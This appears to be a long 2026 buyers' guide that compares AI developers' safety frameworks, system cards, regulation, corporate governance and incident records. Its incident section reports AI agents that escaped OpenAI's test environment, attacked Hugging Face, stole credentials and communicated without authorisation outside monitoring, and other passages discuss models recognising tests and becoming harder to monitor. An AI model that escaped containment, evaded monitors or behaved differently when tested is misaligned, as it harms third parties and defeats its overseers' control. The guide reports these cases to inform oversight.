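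Once progress crosses the threshold, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' tendencies, and better internal testing of its filters. It will publish reports on all these measures, and at least one outside expert will review the reports.

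Alongside this plan, Anthropic recommends what the whole industry should do at the same threshold. Under these recommendations, a developer should argue convincingly that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe, and that no insider could either, including the chief executive. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so a customer can hold the company to its plan but not to this stricter standard.

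Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

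Anthropic had to apply these clauses in 2026, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with the 81 needed. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR thought the threshold could plausibly have been crossed by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not been.

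On 9 November, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a hospital that read only the company's safety pages would have missed the statement to investors.

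The policy requires Anthropic to have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. The filing, however, bases the crossing on models that don't exist yet, so the policy leaves open whether the requirement applies. Anthropic told investors that it was still working out the implications, and a customer could reasonably ask whether the next report will get a compulsory review.

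### Questions that separate firm commitments from loose ones

Buyers can put the same questions to any developer's framework:

- Could an outsider tell whether a model has reached the threshold?
- Who decides what happens next, and can the company's leaders overrule them?
- Who learns of the result: the board, the staff, regulators, the public?
- What must the company then do, and does that depend on its competitors?
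- How can the company change the rules, and must it publish its reasons?

One goal on Anthropic's list of planned safety work would do well on the question about outsiders. In February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with several months of outsiders' findings. Anthropic judged the result itself, and it describes such goals as public targets, not hard commitments. But the goal has a deadline and a comparison that somebody else could repeat, and the research threshold has neither.

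The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts reviewed nine companies, recommends measurable thresholds for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developers can reasonably reply that a precise rule may require something nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that a review a year later found tests in one area that were not designed to establish that margin, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. The company then dropped the figure. A buyer can accept this argument and still ask what evidence would persuade the company that its model had reached a dangerous level.

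Decision-making is a weak point at several companies. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute wants them to lose that power. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers could not tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes. At xAI, the reviewers found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Anthropic names its two decision-makers clearly, but both are insiders, the chief executive and a member of staff.

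A company finds it harder to quietly ignore a bad result when more people know about it. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. Until July it had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance, and it said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. The index advises OpenAI to go further and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a threshold.

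Companies can change their voluntary frameworks, so the procedure for changing them deserves as much attention as the promises they contain. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. The policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of the revisions changed the research threshold.

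The July revision made clear that Anthropic would not count it as a crossing if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed level or slowed. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. The new definition took effect a week before the date on which METR later thought a crossing was plausible. The timing is not evidence that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid a crossing, and the company published its reasoning. But anyone comparing two assessments of the same risk has to check which definition each one used.

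### How four developers weakened their promises to pause

The original appeal of safety frameworks was the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI (a research centre unrelated to the similarly named coalition of public buyers), explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

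Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that promise with conditional ones, which remain in the current text. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match those measures, and delay if necessary. In other circumstances, it "would strongly consider pausing".

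Anthropic bases the change on a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

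The disagreement is largely about what a pause by one company would achieve. It might do little good if rivals caught up within months and released equally capable models with weaker safeguards, but a great deal if rivals or governments responded by slowing down too. A promise that depends on competitors can't produce that response by itself, because each company can wait for the others.

Critics also consider the change a breach of faith. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some no longer trust any developer's safety promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new policy posted in a personal capacity, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the post concedes that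 people easily got the impression that the company had bound itself to the policy, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic replying to the post on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as a binding commitment.

This gives buyers a reason to rely on the written text, including the clause on amendments, and to discount what a developer's staff say about it in conversation.

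OpenAI had moved in the same direction earlier. Its December 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

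Google DeepMind's 2024 framework provided for holding back development or release, or taking extra precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In its February 2025 revision, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that the measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant companies took them. Meta promised in February 2025 to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk if the company could not reduce that risk.

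The Future of Life Institute lists all four companies as having weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns, so they are not neutral observers. Buyers can check the change in wording themselves, but how much it matters depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

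A company can also slow down without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research on more capable ones.

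Six weeks is a long time when rivals are often only a few months behind. But Anthropic itself reported the length and the reasons, and its policy doesn't oblige it to do the same next time. Amodei (2026) announced these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers the steps an improvement but far too small, and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

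### Reading a system card

A safety framework describes what a developer intends to do with all its models, while a system card reports what the developer found in one release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It has sections on their training, use inside OpenAI, dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

A reader first needs to know which model each result describes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates two models, Astra and Sol, as Critical for cybersecurity, its top level, and High for biology and chemistry, one level down. Only Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement. A hospital whose software runs on Sol would get the wrong self-improvement rating if it read only Astra's results.

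GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in the autumn, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts used it to find previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and that it built working attacks. A Critical rating describes what the model can do and doesn't mean that OpenAI protected it badly. A developer that tests less thoroughly could report a lower rating for an equally dangerous model.

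The rating matters because it should determine what the developer does next. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI has released several models with this rating, the important part of the card is its explanation of what standard the safeguards had to meet and who judged that they met it.

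Who ran the tests also affects how much weight a result deserves. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and published its own account, so readers don't depend on OpenAI's summary. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. That left SecureBio a week to test the versions closest to launch, and OpenAI four days to act on the final report.

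The testers had several variants of the same underlying model. One had no safeguards against biological misuse, which let them measure its knowledge. Another lacked the separate filters that scan requests and answers, so the testers could see whether the model itself would refuse. The rest had the full protection customers would get.

The variant without separate filters rarely refused when SecureBio asked for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The fully protected versions had refused throughout, but the model had depended on its separate filters more than earlier models did. Testers with access only to the fully protected versions would have missed this weakness.

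Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic measured the overall risk on Mythos, which it offers only to vetted users. Most customers get Fable, which has stricter filters. A hospital using Fable therefore also has to look up how well those filters work and how often they block harmless requests, which Anthropic acknowledges still happens.

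Readers should also check how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A model with a 10% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A system card that reports single attempts could therefore make the model look much safer than it would be when used by an attacker who keeps trying. Good testers also give the model suitable tools and let it reason at length. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, although it thought the resulting risk was low.

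Even strong elicitation can fail if a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the problem and includes alignment tests of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

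Buyers can often learn more by comparing a system card with the developer's previous one than by reading either alone. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how its models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. InfoQ reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra by reading its written reasoning.

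System cards leave out some of what a buyer needs. Their tests cover the model as the developer supplies it, not a product built on it, such as a hospital's letter-writing assistant with its own instructions, medical records and filters. The tests also describe the model only at release, so Anthropic publishes a separate risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. Buyers of another company's models can ask how it keeps its risk assessments up to date between releases.

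### What the law adds

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and as GovAI notes, they became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | What developers must publish | What goes to authorities or customers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially changed model | Summaries of risks from internal use and reports of serious incidents go to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
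| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework, largely on the Californian model | Incident reports go to the state | Signed in December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | A summary of the training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage serious risks | Technical documentation goes to companies that build on the model; safety reports go to the EU's AI Office | Duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers a year later |

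SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic risk, protect unreleased models, and use outside evaluators. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

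The law thus requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but the company still writes that framework and can reduce its legal duty by loosening it. The threat of a penalty may also encourage companies to word their frameworks cautiously. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so a customer who relied on a broken commitment has no claim under this law.

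Buyers also need to know which document the law covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A promise made only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable under SB 53, although the law also penalises materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

An unclear clause in OpenAI's safety framework has already led to a public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards because OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the framework required them only if the model could also work independently over long periods.

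New York will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, and buyers should check its final text and starting dates before relying on any disclosure under it. Lotz reports continuing debate in Washington over whether federal law should override state rules, so these duties could change.

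The EU's rules give customers the most direct help. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build products on it enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The Code is a recognised way for developers to meet this and other duties. Its signatories keep a standard set of documentation for each model, and normally answer reasonable requests for more information within 14 days. For the most capable models, a separate chapter on safety and security requires a framework and a report to the AI Office before release.

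OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission keeps a public list of signatories. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way. The Commission has been able to demand information from developers and fine them only since August 2026, so buyers can't yet learn much from its enforcement record.

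A hospital that buys a finished letter-writing assistant would not usually receive the model developer's documentation, because the right to it belongs to the software firm that built the assistant. The hospital can ask the firm whether it has obtained the documentation, which version of the model it covers, and how the firm dealt with the limitations it describes. If the hospital builds its own assistant on a rented model, the hospital may be entitled to the documentation.

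## Corporate governance, incident record and conduct

A safety framework restrains a company only if somebody there can delay a profitable launch and enforce the delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a safety team asking for more time when customers are waiting and the company has reserved the computing power. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, recommends asking who can order a pause, who can override it, and what happens to managers who bypass a safeguard. The company should also know whether it could afford a 90-day delay.

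Customers can't watch an AI provider decide what to do when safety is expensive. But charters and stock-market filings show who has the power to decide, and past incidents show how the company behaved in that situation.

### What a company's structure can do

Directors of an ordinary American company mainly serve its shareholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation also names a public purpose, and its directors must weigh profit against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. In his view, Twitter's directors could not have refused such a high offer even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a benefit corporation could also have considered the public.

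Benefit corporation status gives customers only modest reassurance. Directors decide how much weight to give the public's interests, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them over that balance. A company can also give up the status. xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and stopped being one in May 2024, but the Future of Life Institute reports that it still described itself as one in court a year later.

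Control over the board matters because directors can dismiss the chief executive. Some developers give part of that control to a trust or foundation that is meant to put the company's mission before profit. A safety committee can also help, provided it can block a launch rather than only advise against it.

Even a clear legal power can fail in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors responsible for the dismissal then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. But a board that tried to stop a dangerous launch could face the same pressure from staff and investors.

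### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share with no financial value that lets its trustees choose directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board.

The word "generally" covers an important exception. Ortutay reports that the trust alone elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

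Suppose the trustees want to stop a release that every director supports. They can replace three directors, but a majority takes four votes. If the committee protects the seventh director, the trustees' side loses 4 to 3. Stokel-Walker credits the trust with four seats, but that count is right only while the trust and the committee agree about the seventh director.

The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they keep this power even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and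 employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders leave.

This arrangement protects Anthropic from some commercial pressure. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic and sell its models, hold shares that normally carry no vote, so they can't use them to remove directors who delay a launch.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, decides on releases with the Responsible Scaling Officer. He is also one of the founders who hold the controlling share, and his sister Daniela chairs the board. The board can overrule the chief executive, and its committee on safety and risk helps to oversee releases. But the law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on release decisions. The trust can't direct management. Except in the special case where its approval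 is required, it can only replace directors and rely on the new ones to act.

Much therefore depends on Anthropic's trustees. In late October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says the trustees' expertise includes AI safety, so a customer could ask which of them have worked on it.

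Few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma points out that shareholders who want to sue must hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Customers have no such right, but they do benefit from the listing because investor filings can reveal more than the company's safety pages, as the filing on the research threshold did.

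### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of it but appoints and can remove all its directors. These terms date from October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this goes further than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. But the committee's power covers only "safety and security" decisions, and OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions those are.

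At OpenAI, Altman or a delegate normally decides on a release after hearing from the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the committee can overrule them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against the company that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony is the best public evidence that an oversight body at a leading developer has delayed a launch, though nobody has said which models the committee delayed or why.

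The committee's independence is less certain. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two recently appointed directors run businesses that OpenAI lists as customers on its website. The campaign group also found no public evidence that the part-time committee has its own staff.

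OpenAI has dealt with one complaint. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards for the US government. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

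If OpenAI lists on the stock market and its structure depresses the share price, it might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement, according to a prediction quoted in Fortune (2026). The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to any reduction in its power to appoint directors, so regulators would learn of such a change before customers did.

Committees also depend on staff to bring them evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Customers can ask how many people now do this work and who they report to.

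### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable trust or foundation. Google DeepMind is part of Google, Meta is an ordinary company in which Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A conventional company may still act more carefully than one with an elaborate structure, and its board can stop a launch. But an outsider cannot identify anyone at these companies with both that power and a duty to put safety first.

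| Developer | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule that decision | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust, indirectly, by replacing directors | The trust controls only three of seven seats without others' consent |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's safety committee; the company's board | Most directors sit on both boards |
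| Google DeepMind | Executives | Google's management and its parent company's board | No known body can halt a release independently of executives |
| Meta | Executives | The board | Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders |
| xAI | Not clear from its published documents | SpaceX's management and board | No published procedure links test results to a release decision |

### Whistleblowers

Employees are sometimes the only people who know that a company skipped a test or hid a result. If they can report it safely, the problem has a better chance of reaching the board, a regulator or the press. A company's treatment of whistleblowers is therefore useful evidence for buyers, who can't observe its internal practices.

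The Future of Life Institute scored nine developers' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, and the other four averaged 0.5 or less. The institute gave zero where it found no information, so a low score can reflect either secrecy or a bad policy. Google's score is based partly on its survey answers, because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own.

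The individual scores are more useful than the averages. Anthropic scored 10 for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators, and OpenAI scored 0. OpenAI scored 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and Anthropic scored 0. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within seven days. None of the nine companies commits to monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends.

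A company's written policy may differ from how it treats people who speak out. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. In March 2025 Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who had published a critical memoir. The arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book but did not rule on whether its claims were true. Meta called the memoir a mixture of old news and false accusations. The memoir is not mainly about AI, but the case could still discourage a Meta engineer from raising a safety concern.

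In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. The same year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

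California's SB 53 now bars large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. They must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. The law protects staff whose work involves serious safety incidents, so it may not help a salesperson who notices a misleading claim. A buyer can ask whether the company has released all current and former staff from any promise not to criticise its safety practices, and will confirm this in writing.

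### Reading an incident record

Buyers can assess a developer's incident record by looking at how much harm each incident did, how soon the company disclosed it, what the company changed, and whether the same kind of failure happened again. A count of incidents is of little use because every large developer has had some.

In the most serious known case of 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment during testing at the company and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures, roughly 700 agents took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's live servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

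OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it and told the police. OpenAI made its own announcement on 21 July. It later published facts that reflected badly on it, such as that the systems it uses to monitor models' written reasoning had not covered these tests. A buyer can give OpenAI credit for this candour, but can also take into account that the victim disclosed the attack first.

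Similar incidents had occurred before the attack. In May, OpenAI's staff noticed agents communicating in an unauthorised way but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the company did not need to stop them. After an internal server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

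OpenAI's response went further than it needed to if the company only wanted to look careful. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI promised more secure research environments and wider monitoring. It also slowed some training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% in computing power.

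Less reassuringly, OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, although the company's safety framework did not yet include safeguards for models with that rating. Customers can ask OpenAI which safeguards it has since added to the framework, and whether any agents have escaped a test environment since August.

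Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left the models without proper isolation. The group considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Similar failures at three developers give buyers a reason to ask every provider how it contains models during testing.

eSecurity Planet reported in October 2026 that AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said its agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, source code or model parameters. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral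 replied that it had followed research standards.

This breach was much less serious than the theft of a model, judging by what the intruders reached. But outsiders found the weakness, and a hospital whose details were exposed would care how soon Anthropic told it. It could also ask whether Anthropic has since checked its other software suppliers.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a relative's suicide. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. That month, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry.

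These cases involve the most serious harm described here, but the evidence about who is responsible is the least settled. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and an inquiry may end without any finding. Buyers can learn more from documents released in court, especially those that show what staff knew and when. They can also compare the date of the first warnings with the date the company changed the product.

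The number of lawsuits against a provider is a poor basis for comparison. Far more people in crisis will use a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than one sold mainly to businesses, so its provider can face more lawsuits even if both chatbots respond equally well. The cases are also less relevant to a hospital buying a tool to draft discharge letters than to a school giving teenagers a chatbot.

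### Why a company that reports more can look worse

Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. The first monitors its systems closely, detects 15 and publishes 12, while the second is careless, detects five and publishes two. A buyer who counts published incidents would conclude that the second developer is six times safer.

Buyers can estimate how fully a developer reports its incidents by starting with those that victims, journalists, courts or other outsiders brought to light. If ten such cases exist and the developer had already published eight, it probably discloses most of what it finds. If it had published only one, its short list is little evidence that it has had few incidents. The method is unreliable with small numbers and can't reveal failures known only inside the company, but it does reward companies for disclosing incidents before outsiders do.

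Buyers can also look at how much a company explains about its incidents. A useful incident report gives dates, describes the damage, identifies what the company missed and lists changes that others can check later. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company approaches containment, monitoring and incident disclosure. Customers can compare the company's conduct in its next incident with that account.

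### Military work and the Pentagon dispute

Almost every buyer would count a slow response to a security breach against a provider. But buyers disagree about military work. Some consider it a duty to a democratic government, while others object to it, so a buyer can decide which uses it objects to before looking at any company's record.

A buyer that rejects all military work has few large developers to choose from. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses and reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral also seek defence contracts. Most buyers will therefore compare the limits that companies set on military use.

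Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude led to a public conflict with the Pentagon in February 2026. At the time, Claude was approved for use in classified military systems, where Anthropic worked with the data company Palantir. The Pentagon demanded use of the model without Anthropic's restrictions, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons. On 27 February the Trump administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

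The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Someone who shares that view could regard Anthropic as an unreliable contractor, while someone who wants firm limits could point out that Anthropic lost a contract to keep them, which is stronger evidence than a statement of principle.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the same day. Altman said it included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. Critics thought OpenAI was taking advantage of a rival's punishment. The Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* quotes Altman's later admission that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and the explanation that OpenAI had been trying to calm the dispute. To compare the two companies'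 limits properly, a buyer would need the full contracts, including the terms on who checks how the military uses the models.

Anthropic also had critics who agreed with its conclusion. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thinks generative AI should not control weapons at all. But she blamed Anthropic for years of exaggerated claims that had persuaded the government to use the technology for such work.

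### Claude and the Minab strike

The day after the order against Anthropic, the United States and Israel began their war on Iran. A strike that day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, cites the Washington Post as the source of the reported link between Claude and the strike. The six-month phase-out had just begun, so the order did not rule out military use of Claude at the time.

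Amodei later said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Future of Life Institute's index, sees this as a flaw in the red lines. They forbid certain uses but permit AI-assisted targeting, so even a fatal mistake by Claude would not have violated them.

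The Defense Department declined to comment in March on whether it was using Claude in the war. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military choose targets, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

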